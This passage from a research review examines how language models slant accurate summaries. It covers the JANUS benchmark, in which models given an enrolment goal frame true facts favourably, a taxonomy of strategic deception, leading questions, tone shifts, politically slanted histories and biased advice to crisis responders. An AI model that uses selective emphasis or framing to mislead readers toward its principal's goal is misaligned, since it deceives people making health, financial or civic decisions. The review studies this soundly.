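The design also gave the models little reason to omit anything, because the six facts total about 60 words and fit even in a short summary. The near-zero result for selection is therefore good evidence about short lists of facts but not about long documents, since a model condensing a 12-page trial report has to discard most of it.

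Average distortion across the five scores was lowest for GPT-5.4 Mini (0.042) and GPT-5.4 (0.056), and highest for DeepSeek v4 with thinking (0.114). This average is only a rough summary because the scores have different scales. Larger models were not reliably more neutral. Average distortion was lower for the 70-billion-parameter Llama (0.081) than for the 8-billion-parameter one (0.105), but for Qwen3 without thinking it rose slightly with size, from 0.073 to 0.078.

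Thinking had a mixed effect on the average. It raised the average for DeepSeek from 0.064 to 0.114 and for the middle-sized Qwen3 from 0.077 to 0.094, made little difference for the smallest Qwen3, and lowered it for the largest from 0.078 to 0.067. Framing, taken by itself, rose with thinking in all four comparisons, though by only 0.011 in one. This may be because the model uses its reasoning to work out how to serve the goal, but JANUS scores only the final text and can't test this.

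Distortion also varied by subject: it was strongest in media, workplace and finance scenarios and close to zero in law for most models. Giannouris and colleagues suggest that distortion is strongest where institutional persuasion is familiar, while legal writing has norms of caution. This explanation is plausible for models that learn from human text, but the comparison rests on 20 scenarios per domain.

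The benchmark includes no Claude or Gemini models, and it doesn't cover the strongest public models of December 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4). Neither size nor thinking predicted the results well, so it would be a mistake to assume that newer models distort less or more.

### How much weight the scores can bear

GPT-5.5 drafted the facts, and the researchers reviewed all 960, amending 6.7% of the adverse facts and 1.7% of the favourable ones. Using invented facts prevents a model from falling back on what it already knows about a real product. The drawback is that each fact needs a fixed label, adverse or favourable, and real facts are often ambiguous. An $8,900 maximum is a large bill, but it also limits the bill, so a clerk who called it "protection" would be pointing out something true.

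The weakest part of the method is probably the framing judge, Qwen3 8B, a small model that is also one of the models under test. The researchers checked 100 of its marks by hand and agreed with 79. Of the other 21, the judge's mark was higher than the human one in 16 cases and lower in five. Subtracting one summary's mark from the other's removes this error if the judge overrates both equally, but leaves some of it in if the judge overrates promotional prose more.

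Scores from a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, also showed wording shifting toward the goal, but by more. Framing distortion was 0.294 for summaries by Qwen3 8B, compared with 0.185 under the first judge, and 0.315 for those by Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.234. The change of judge did not clearly favour either model family. The direction of the effect therefore looks secure, but its size depends considerably on which model is the judge.

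The results also depend on the neutral summary, whose system message tells the model to use only the facts provided. The goal-driven message lacks this instruction. Deleting the instruction for two models reduced the ordering distortion from 0.092 to 0.071 in one and from 0.085 to 0.055 in the other, and barely changed the remaining scores. The main pattern remained, but the instruction may account for part of the shift in order.

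The prompt assigns the role and the goal together, so nobody can tell whether the words "enrolment specialist" alone would have changed the summary. A neutral instruction also doesn't guarantee a neutral text. The neutral summary of the health plan ended by warning that the family's costs would be "unpredictable", a judgment that the six facts don't state. Some of the measured distortion may therefore come from the goal removing a discouraging tone as well as adding an encouraging one. An auditor choosing a baseline for a system in use would face the same difficulty.

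Two annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries, without knowing which summary in each pair was goal-driven, and said whether either gave a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted. They picked the goal-driven summary in 28 of 50 judgments on the 25 pairs with the highest JANUS scores, and in 7 of 50 on the 25 pairs with the lowest. The scores therefore track something that informed people find misleading. But the annotators had all six facts, unlike most readers of a summary, and no reader in this research made a decision, so we can't tell from these results how many families would have enrolled. Measuring that would take experiments in which people read slanted summaries and then make a decision.

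The researchers kept the role and goal the same but told two models to cover every fact without softening or amplifying any. Framing distortion fell by nearly two-thirds in both, from 0.185 to 0.065 in one and from 0.234 to 0.087 in the other. The models could evidently write more evenly when asked, but an organisation that wants enrolments has no obvious motive to ask.

### Paltering and pragmatic distortion

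People also mislead each other with true statements, which psychologists call paltering. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines it as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". For example, a buyer asks whether a car has ever had problems, and the seller knows it has failed to start twice in the past year. Answering "never" would be a lie, but the seller could palter by replying that the car handles very well and started last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. This differs from a lie of omission because the seller says something chosen to leave the wrong idea, rather than just keeping quiet.

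Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, can work almost as well as lying. In one experiment, 80 students played landowners and negotiated face to face with a buyer secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial use than for housing, and the buyer planned to use it commercially. When sellers asked about those plans, some buyers told the truth, some said they would build housing, and some replied, accurately, that they had only developed residential property before.

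| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Lowest price sellers would accept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The true but misleading answer lowered the price by $7.2 million, and the lie lowered it by $8.4 million. The difference was not statistically significant, but with fewer than 30 sellers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. The sellers' trust fell sharply in both groups when they learned of the buyer's real plan.

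Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives, of whom 52% reported paltering in at least some of their negotiations and 21% reported telling outright lies. These figures warrant caution because one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has faced allegations of data fabrication in other research, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the paper's data, three of her co-authors report that she was involved in collecting data for the survey but not for any other study in the paper, which includes the land experiment.

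Paltering only partly fits the enrolment specialist's summary. A person who palters knows what the listener will wrongly conclude, and JANUS provides no evidence about whether a model represents the reader's beliefs. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by classifying misleading output according to its effect. The three mechanisms in its taxonomy are fabrication of false content, omission of relevant truths, and pragmatic distortion, in which technically true statements mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication.

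The taxonomy treats intent separately, on a scale from behavioural to strategic deception. In behavioural deception, misleading output is a side effect of training. Strategic deception requires evidence that the system has an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and chooses its words for that reason. JANUS shows that output changes when the objective changes. Shi and colleagues count this kind of comparison as one way to look for strategic deception, but the output might equally change because the model has learned that enrolment specialists write cheerfully.

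Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 benchmarks for deceptive output and found that nearly all tested for fabrication, but only 18% tested for omission. Three touched on pragmatic distortion, but none made it the main subject, and JANUS addresses that gap. Most benchmarks probably test for fabrication because it takes less work to check. A tester can look up whether a statement is false, but has to judge what a reader would infer from a true one.

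Slant in judgment calls is broader than pragmatic distortion. Shi and colleagues define deception as output that systematically produces false beliefs. The seller of the land was left with a false belief about the buyer's plans, but a family that enrols after reading "just $8,900" may believe nothing false. They know the figure and now feel that it is small. If enrolling was a defensible choice anyway, the summary has changed their decision without deceiving them in this sense.

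### When the slant comes from the question

The reader can also introduce slant by asking a leading question. A doctor who asks a model "Is this drug a good choice for her?" may get a different answer from one who asks "Is this drug too risky for her?", even if the model has the same trial report both times.

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 756 cases: 294 from law, 200 from finance, 100 from medicine and the rest from simulated robotics. In most of the legal cases, the task is to identify the type of problem a person has described. In one, somebody wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed, and doesn't know which office to name. The correct category is "courts", and a tempting wrong one is "consumer". The finance task is to classify questions about money in the same way, and the medical task is to make a diagnosis from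 a published case report.

For each case, the researchers changed the question but not the facts. A neutral question asks which of four options is right. A leading question names one of them, as in "Is this a consumer question?" Other versions add a premise that points toward an option, such as the customer's dissatisfaction with the store. Nine open-weight models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters answered every version of the law, finance and medicine questions.

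The models answered 55% to 62% of neutral multiple-choice questions correctly. Accuracy ranged from 67% to 90% when the question named the correct option without an added premise, and from 28% to 61% when it named a wrong option. Mistral 7B was the most affected by the suggestions, with 88% accuracy when the question named the correct option and 28% when it named a wrong one.

Larger models were less affected. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 50 percentage points lower with the unhelpful question than with the helpful one, while Llama 3.1 70B's was only six points lower. Google's Gemma 3 showed a weaker version of the same trend, with gaps of 60, 43 and 34 points from the smallest model to the largest. Kim and colleagues used a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, only for the robotics cases. On the other subjects they tested only open models and did not let them reason before answering, so the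 size of the effect in current leading systems is unknown.

The paper also reports that a misleading premise does little harm unless the question also names the wrong option. This finding is hard to interpret because, in the published templates, the version with only a misleading premise still names the correct option, as in "Is this a courts question, based on" the customer's dissatisfaction. That would help explain why models scored higher on these versions than on neutral questions.

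Under the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a case only if it answers every version correctly. On multiple choice, the best model did this in 35% of cases and the worst in 1.4%. Every model scored zero on yes-or-no questions, but this overstates how poorly they did, because each case has about 60 such versions and one wrong answer fails the whole case. Some of the questions are also awkward even for people, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?"

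Every question in *Framing QA* has a correct answer, so a checker could catch the error when a model follows a misleading question. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, come closer to the doctor's situation. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the abstracts of clinical trials on a treatment and asked for a short answer to either a positive question ("Does X work for Y?") or a negative one ("Does X not work for Y?"). Another model then classified each answer by whether it presented the outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain compared with the alternative treatment.

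Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for an answer to the positive question and one to the negative question. The gap was wider (78.4% against 70.7%) in conversations of several turns, where the simulated patient kept pressing the same view. Simpler comparisons of the texts showed almost none of this difference. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, pairs of answers to opposite questions scored only 0.01 to 0.03 lower than pairs of answers to the same question.

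The 4-point gap is modest and may not come only from positive and negative framing. The comparison pairs used the same question twice, so any change in wording might produce some of the gap. A fairer baseline would pair two positive questions worded differently. The measure also records only whether two answers disagree, so a model that always contradicted the patient would score the same as one that always agreed.

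A doctor who suspects that the wording of her question shaped the answer can ask it again with the opposite framing. If the two answers conflict, the wording may not be the cause, because nearly a quarter of paired answers in these tests conflicted even when the question was unchanged.

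## Summaries that change the tone of their source

A language model can change the tone of a text when summarising it, even if nobody has given the model a goal. JANUS cannot detect such changes, because it compares two summaries by the same model. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) instead compared summaries with their sources. Six models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. A separate experiment tested whether a change of tone affected what readers said they would buy.

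### Scores for tone and for use of the opening

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The framing-change rate is the share of summaries whose label differs from their source's.

An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gives the example of a customer's review of a Samsung tablet. The customer called the tablet fun and useful and praised its apps and weight, but complained about the storage and battery and ultimately returned it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentioned the apps and customisation but was mostly about the faults and the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative.

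Everything in that summary is also in the review, but the mix of praise and complaint is different. The customer returned the tablet, so the summary arguably conveys their verdict better than the review does. A changed label therefore doesn't always mean a worse summary.

The labels also contain errors. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the customers' star ratings on 92% of 500 reviews. If it mislabels 8% of texts, and its errors on a review and on the summary are independent, about 15% of pairs (2 × 0.08 × 0.92) would get different labels even if no summary had changed the tone. The errors probably aren't independent, because a review that is hard to label tends to have a summary that is hard to label in the same way. Star ratings are also only a rough guide to tone. Still, three of the six models had framing-change rates between 14.5% and 16% on reviews, and labelling errors could account for much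 of that.

The second score concerns primacy bias, here meaning too much attention to the start of a source. The researchers cut each source into three equal parts. They then used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction, measures how close each part is to the summary. A summary counts as biased if

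similarity to the beginning > similarity to the middle + 0.05

A summary counts as favouring the beginning of its source if it scores 0.90 for the beginning and 0.84 for the middle, but not if it scores 0.90 and 0.86. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's referees that the margin of 0.05 was a simple heuristic. The formula doesn't include the end of the source, so a summary that drew equally on the beginning and the end but neglected the middle would also count as favouring the beginning.

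The score also depends on the assumption that every part of a source deserves equal attention. The area chair who oversaw the peer review rejected this for interviews, because summarising a text would be pointless if all its parts mattered equally. Presenters often introduce the subject at the start of an interview, so a good summary would resemble that introduction.

### How often the six models changed the tone

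| Model | Framing change, reviews | Framing change, interviews | Opening favoured, reviews | Opening favoured, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

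The published averages, each the mean of twelve figures, are 26.42% for framing change and 10.12% for primacy bias. The earlier version, which covered only the first four models, reported 21.86% and 5.94%. The two newest models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, raised the averages because together they average 35.5% for framing change and 18.5% for primacy bias. Gemma 3 is also the largest of the five open models, so neither a newer nor a larger model was a safeguard here. All six models are far weaker than today's leading models, whose rates could be higher or lower.

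The source reviews were also unusually long. The researchers chose the 1,000 longest reviews that fit their length limit, reasoning that primacy bias is stronger in long texts. The reviews averaged about 2,180 tokens, or well over a thousand words.

Most changes in the review summaries were toward neutral. For Llama 3 8B, 9.5% of summaries became neutral, 3.7% became positive and 1.3% became negative. The other three models in the earlier version showed the same pattern, and Phi-3 mini turned 21.2% of all reviews from positive to neutral. In the interview summaries, the tone mainly shifted between neutral and negative, in both directions. A doctor might not object to a summary that removes excitement, but she would want to know if it removed alarm, as 9% to 13% of the interview summaries did by turning a negative source neutral.

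### Whether the change affected what people would buy

In the purchase experiment, researchers showed 70 people either original reviews of products such as headlamps and radios or models' summaries of those reviews. Readers of the original reviews said they would buy the product in 52.3% of cases, and readers of the summaries in 83.7%, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. The summaries also raised the price readers were willing to pay by 4.5%.

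According to the paper's abstract, people were 32% more likely to buy, but that figure is the difference in percentage points between the rounded rates, 84% and 52%. In relative terms, readers of the summaries were 60% more likely to say they would buy (83.7/52.3 = 1.60). Presenting the absolute change as a relative one made the effect sound smaller than it was.

However, the experiment tested only large changes of tone. *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, published by the researchers' own university, UC San Diego, says that they picked examples with extreme changes, such as negative to positive. All the original reviews were neutral or negative, and all the summaries were positive.

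In the four models with a published breakdown, only 3.7% to 4.0% of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. If each of these raised purchases by 31 percentage points and no other summary had any effect, 100 shoppers who each read one random summary would make about one extra purchase in total. UC San Diego's opening claim that customers are 32% more likely to buy after reading a chatbot's summary is true of the chosen examples, but not of chatbot summaries in general.

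The reported chi-squared value of 78 implies about 690 decisions, or roughly ten per reader, if the two conditions were equal in size. The test treats those decisions as independent, but one person's ten answers tend to resemble each other, so the test overstates the certainty. The gap is probably still real, because with 35 readers in each condition and one answer from each, the same percentages would give a value of about 8, above the usual significance threshold of 3.84.

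The cause of the gap is less clear. A summary is shorter than a review and leaves out detail, and either difference might make a product more appealing. Adding a third group that read summaries in the original tone would have separated the effect of tone from the effect of summarising. Human summarisers might also change the tone of a review, perhaps as often as language models do. When a referee raised this, Alessa and colleagues agreed that their results could not settle it.

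A positive summary of a negative review also misreports the customer's opinion, even if each sentence in it is accurate. A checker can catch this by comparing the summary's verdict with the customer's. The two summaries of the stroke trial are harder to check because a trial report contains no verdict on a particular patient.

### Eighteen attempted remedies

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways to reduce these changes and the models' factual errors, and found none that worked across the board. The earlier version gives results for five of them, used with Llama 3 8B on the reviews:

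| Method | What it does | Framing change | Opening favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Weighted token decoding | Makes negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Mirostat decoding | Keeps the text about equally predictable throughout | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Weighted summaries | Summarises each third separately, with equal space | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Self-awareness prompt | Tells the model to omit nothing and keep the tone | 15.2% | 22.9% |
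| Position-invariant shuffle | Puts the source's sentences in random order first | 21.2% | 11.5% |

Only two of the five methods reduced framing changes, and all five increased primacy bias. The larger reduction in framing changes, from 14.5% to 13.6%, is nine fewer changed summaries in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Mirostat decoding did reduce primacy bias in Phi-3 mini by 1.2 percentage points, but it made the larger models worse.

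Weighted summaries give each third of the review equal space, yet the share that seemed to favour the opening more than doubled. Customers often say what they think overall at the start of a long review, so the opening may resemble any good summary of it. If so, the primacy score partly measures how people write reviews, and a rise in it is weak evidence that a remedy did harm.

Weighted token decoding has a different problem. A model that avoids negative words will write fewer summaries that are gloomier than their sources, but it may make some too cheerful. In a summary of the stroke trial, for example, it might avoid words about bleeding.

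The self-awareness prompt worked slightly better on interviews, where it lowered Llama 3 8B's framing-change rate from 21.9% to 21.0%. In JANUS, a similar instruction removed nearly two-thirds of the framing distortion. The effect may have been larger there because the instruction countered a goal that pulled the wording in one direction, whereas these models had no such goal.

Some of the 18 methods addressed factual errors instead. Models were shown real news stories from after their training, along with negated copies, and had to judge whether each version was true. Asking for a confidence level with each answer raised the share of pairs in which Phi-3 mini judged both versions correctly from 8% to 29%, and raised Llama 3.2 3B's share from 15% to 23%, but did not help Llama 3 8B. The widely quoted 60% hallucination rate comes from this news task, though Live Science wrongly attributes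 it to questions about products.

### Accurate history with a political slant

Shoppers may not choose a headlamp carefully, and reviews are already opinions. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) used accounts of real events in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They recruited 1,912 people who matched the US population on several characteristics and randomly assigned each to one of four versions of the same history.

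Participants in all four groups read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when some 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, when students campaigned for courses on the histories and cultures of people of colour. One group read Wikipedia's accounts. A second read summaries by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which the researchers had told to act as a historian and teacher. The other two groups read GPT-4o summaries with a liberal or a conservative slant.

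In *Generating the Past*, which appears to report the same experiment, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) describe how they produced the slant. Before asking for a summary, they gave the model political questions from a national survey, with the answers a liberal or a conservative would typically give. The model thus received opinions, much as the models in JANUS received a goal, and its account of a strike changed to suit those opinions.

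After each text, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. These are judgment calls. The researchers placed the answers on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
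| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. All three differences are statistically significant, but a *d* of 0.14 is small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default summary would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the text made no difference.

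The liberal version moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservative readers. The default version had no significant effect in any of the three groups. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, so this need not contradict the overall result. But Shu and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which can measure evidence for the absence of an effect, and found moderate evidence of no effect in each group. The evidence that GPT-4o shifts opinions by default is therefore weaker than the overall comparison suggests.

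Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, describes the slant as a matter of framing, tone and emphasis, with every fact accurate. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, or rule out that the choice of material also played a part. The researchers checked that every version contained the answers to the same few knowledge questions, but the versions could otherwise differ in content.

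The default summary also differed from Wikipedia in readability. GPT-4o's sentences tended to be shorter, and its readers answered more of the knowledge questions correctly (*d* = 0.48). Readers who learn more about a strike may become more sympathetic to the strikers even if the summary has no slant. Better recall cannot explain the difference between the liberal and conservative versions, though, because both improved recall but moved opinions in opposite directions. The 0.31-point gap between those two versions is the experiment's clearest evidence that changing an accurate text can change its readers' views.

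Wikipedia isn't a neutral standard either, as Karell and colleagues acknowledge. A default summary that moves readers 0.10 points relative to Wikipedia might be slanted, or it might correct a slant in Wikipedia. Shu and colleagues report that GPT-4o also tended toward liberal framing when it described other such events, including anti-union protests, even without being told to act as a historian.

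The researchers chose events that few Americans know well. Karell told Dolan that accounts of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect, because people already hold firm views on them. On this reasoning, an accurate summary should influence a professional most when the subject is new to her, which is also when she is most likely to want one.

### Framing and belief in single statements

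Changing a reader's opinion of an event is different from changing whether she believes a statement about it. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested belief to validate FrameRef, a dataset of factual claims that a language model has reworded in five ways without changing what they assert. For example, "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas" becomes "It is widely acknowledged that Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas". Other versions cite an unnamed authority, add emotional or sensational language, or associate the claim with prestige.

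The researchers tested 20 true claims and 20 false ones, each in its original wording and all five rewordings. They had 120 people judge 20 claims each without looking anything up, for 2,400 judgments in total. Wording affected how often people accepted false claims (*p* = 0.038). For true claims, the differences were small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.23).

The researchers did not detect an effect for true claims, but this doesn't establish that wording hardly matters in an accurate summary, which contains only true statements. A significant result beside an insignificant one also doesn't establish that the two effects differ. The significant result is itself fragile, because the test doesn't account for each person having supplied 20 of the judgments.

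More importantly, FrameRef tests whether framing makes people believe a claim, but a doctor probably believes that 85% of patients were still taking the drug, however the summary is worded. The wording matters to her because it affects whether 85% seems good. The history experiment tests whether framing changes what people conclude, which an accurate text could easily do without making its claims more believable.

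FrameRef also suggests that familiarity may not protect readers. People who said they knew a topic well were more confident, but they were also more likely to accept false claims about it. De Lima and colleagues report framing effects in this group, but they compared acceptance of each wording with 50%, and acceptance of the original wording was itself 66%. These readers' high acceptance may therefore reflect overconfidence more than framing.

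### Clinical summaries and the nudge argument

Doctors can increasingly read a model's summary of a patient's record. Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan discussed the risks in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, in January 2024. They pointed out that a summary has no single correct content or order. "Variations in summary length, organization, and tone could all nudge clinician interpretations," they wrote, as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024), and this can happen even if no one intends it.

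EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* describes a small demonstration in which Goodman gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4, the same anonymised discharge documents several times with the same prompt. The summaries differed in which conditions they listed and which parts of the patient's history they emphasised. Two doctors could therefore use the same prompt on the same record and read different accounts of the patient. This variation does not necessarily lean in one direction across many patients, but it could still matter for a patient whose heart condition was left out of the summary.

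In a second demonstration, summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions differed in clinically important ways depending on whether the prompt mentioned concern about a heart attack or about pneumonia. Such a prompt is also a leading question, but it is harder to criticise because a doctor who suspects pneumonia has good reason to ask for the relevant history. If the summary then omits whatever points to a heart problem, it will seem to confirm her suspicion, and she may not realise that her prompt produced the agreement.

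In the third example, a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a cough, and the model's summary wrongly added "fever". Fever completes the usual set of pneumonia symptoms, so adding it could make a doctor more likely to diagnose pneumonia. A fact checker could catch this error, but not the differences in emphasis.

These examples show that summaries vary, but not that the variation changes what doctors do. Goodman and her co-authors rely on earlier research on framing for the second point, and they call for clinical studies of the summaries themselves.

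### Stigmatising language in chart notes

The closest experimental evidence comes from a study that did not involve AI. Goddu and colleagues' *Do Words Matter?* (2018) tested whether the language in a patient's chart affects the next clinician who reads it. HealthDay News (2018) reports that 413 medical students and residents took part, 54% of those the researchers approached. Each participant was randomly assigned a simulated note in either neutral or stigmatising language, according to a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site (*Do words matter?*, 2018). As a hypothetical example, the neutral note might record that a patient is still in severe pain, and the stigmatising note that he claims to be.

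| Score | Neutral note | Stigmatising note |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the patient (higher is more positive) | 25.1 | 20.3 |
| Pain management (higher is more aggressive) | 5.3 | 4.7 |

Both differences are statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). Participants who read the stigmatising note were less sympathetic to the patient and chose to treat his pain less aggressively. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison even though nearly half of those approached did not respond. But the participants were trainees making decisions about a patient on paper. More experienced clinicians, or clinicians who could speak to the patient, might respond differently.

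Trainees who recognised the note as stigmatising were still more likely to think worse of the patient and treat their pain less aggressively, according to CPSO Dialogue, a magazine published by Ontario's medical regulator. Goddu is more hopeful about prompting, saying in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Broken Records* (2018) that participants, when prompted, seemed able to reflect on how the words conveyed respect and empathy. That may help people who write notes, but it does less for a reader who has already formed an impression.

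A reader could have a reason to respond to a phrase like "claims to be in pain", since the colleague who wrote it may have seen something that made her doubt the patient. But she may also be prejudiced, and the next clinician often cannot tell which. Mary Catherine Beach, one of the researchers, notes that the record may be a new clinician's only source of information about a patient.

A language model that summarises the record might repeat the loaded word, replace it with a neutral one or strengthen it. If it repeats the word without saying who wrote it, one clinician's doubt can read like an established fact about the patient. If it replaces the word with a neutral one, it changes the tone of its source. Alessa and colleagues would count that as a framing change, even though it might well improve the patient's care. A summary's fidelity to its source and its fairness to the patient therefore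 need separate measures.

### What comparisons of AI and clinician summaries measure

The usual measures of quality don't cover most of these concerns. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a study from the University of California, San Francisco, compared the physician's summary with a language model's for each of 100 hospital stays lasting three to six days. Twenty-two senior physicians judged the summaries without knowing who or what had written them, with two reviewers for each summary.

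The reviewers rated the two kinds of summary about equally for overall quality and did not clearly prefer either. The model's summaries were more concise and coherent, but less comprehensive and more likely to contain errors, though the reviewers thought the potential for harm was low.

A comprehensiveness score measures how much a summary omits, but not whether the omissions favor one side of a decision. Suppose two summaries each leave out three of ten important facts. If one omits a mixture and the other omits only reasons for caution, they get the same score, though only the second is slanted. Conciseness ratings have a similar limitation, because a reader may welcome the removal of superfluous detail without knowing which side it supported. The harm ratings are also predictions, since the reviewers assessed the texts but did not use them to treat patients.

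These studies do not show whether the tone or emphasis of an AI summary changes clinicians' decisions. Goodman and her co-authors showed that AI summaries of the same patient vary, and the San Francisco researchers measured the quality of such summaries, but neither recorded what clinicians decided after reading them. Goddu and colleagues recorded treatment decisions, but for notes that no model had summarised. A direct test would randomly assign clinicians to accurate AI summaries of the same record that differed only in tone or emphasis, and compare what they prescribed.

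A test with clinicians would need to be large. Seventy people were enough to reveal a gap of 31 percentage points among shoppers who read extreme examples. Researchers would need about 1,560 clinicians in each group, each making one decision, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in prescribing from 50% to 55%.

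## Instructions versus descriptions in advice to crisis responders

Decision-support software can phrase its advice as an instruction, such as "call the police", or as a description, such as "this man may become violent". In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested whether the phrasing matters when the model giving the advice is biased against some of the people it assesses.

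### Eight calls to a crisis line

The researchers recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university mailing lists. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and contacting the police. The rule was to contact the police only if the man might turn violent. A wrong choice could expose a medical crew to a violent man, or endanger a man who posed no threat by sending the police.

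Each summary described the man as white or African-American and either indicated that he was Muslim or did not mention religion. MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, an article from the researchers' university, gives the example of an African-American man who is delirious at home and has not taken drugs or alcohol because he is a practising Muslim. The researchers assigned race and religion at random, so the same call could concern a white man for one participant and an African-American man for another. Random assignment makes bias measurable even though nobody knows the right decision for any call. If participants send the police to African-American men more often, the cause must be race or chance.

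One group, of 102 clinicians and 108 non-experts, decided without advice. The other four groups, each with 79 to 90 clinicians and 94 to 114 non-experts, received advice from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Two of these groups had a version that was equally likely to recommend calling the police whatever the man's race or religion. The other two had a version that the researchers had deliberately biased to recommend calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. The researchers produced this bias by training the model further on just 2,000 short sentences. The participants did not know that the model might be biased.

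For each version, one group saw instructions and the other saw flags. An instruction read, for example, "our model thinks you should call for police help", and the matching flag read "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the model favoured medical help, the instruction groups saw that recommendation and the flag groups saw no flag.

The biased and unbiased models give different advice, so comparing them does not test framing. Comparing instructions with flags comes much closer, because both express the same output in different words.

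### How the advice changed decisions

Adam and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of a police call are the probability that a participant calls the police divided by the probability that they don't, and the ratio compares those odds between two groups of men. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. If participants called the police for 40% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean that they did so for about 51% of African-American men. The table compares African-American with white men, and Muslim men with those whose religion the summary did not mention. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

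| Advice | Clinicians: race | Clinicians: religion | Non-experts: race | Non-experts: religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) |
| Unbiased instructions | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 0.89 (0.66–1.20) | 1.07 (0.79–1.46) |
| Biased instructions | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) |
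| Unbiased flags | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 1.14 (0.82–1.58) | 0.78 (0.56–1.10) |
| Biased flags | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

Clinicians and non-experts showed no measurable bias against African-American or Muslim men when they received no advice. Instructions from the biased model made both groups significantly more likely to call the police for these men, but flags from the same model did not.

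The experiment may still have missed some of the participants' biases. Adam and colleagues point out that the summaries stated race and religion explicitly, and that a name, an accent or a photograph might have brought out prejudices that an explicit statement did not.

Clinical training gave no detectable protection against biased instructions. The race ratios for clinicians and non-experts were almost identical, and the intervals for religion overlapped heavily. The decision was not strictly medical, so this is weak evidence about how clinicians would respond to advice on a prescription. The clinicians' answers are probably more reliable than the non-experts', because the researchers removed 2,347 duplicate responses from non-experts and only 15 from clinicians.

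### Whether the flags made the difference

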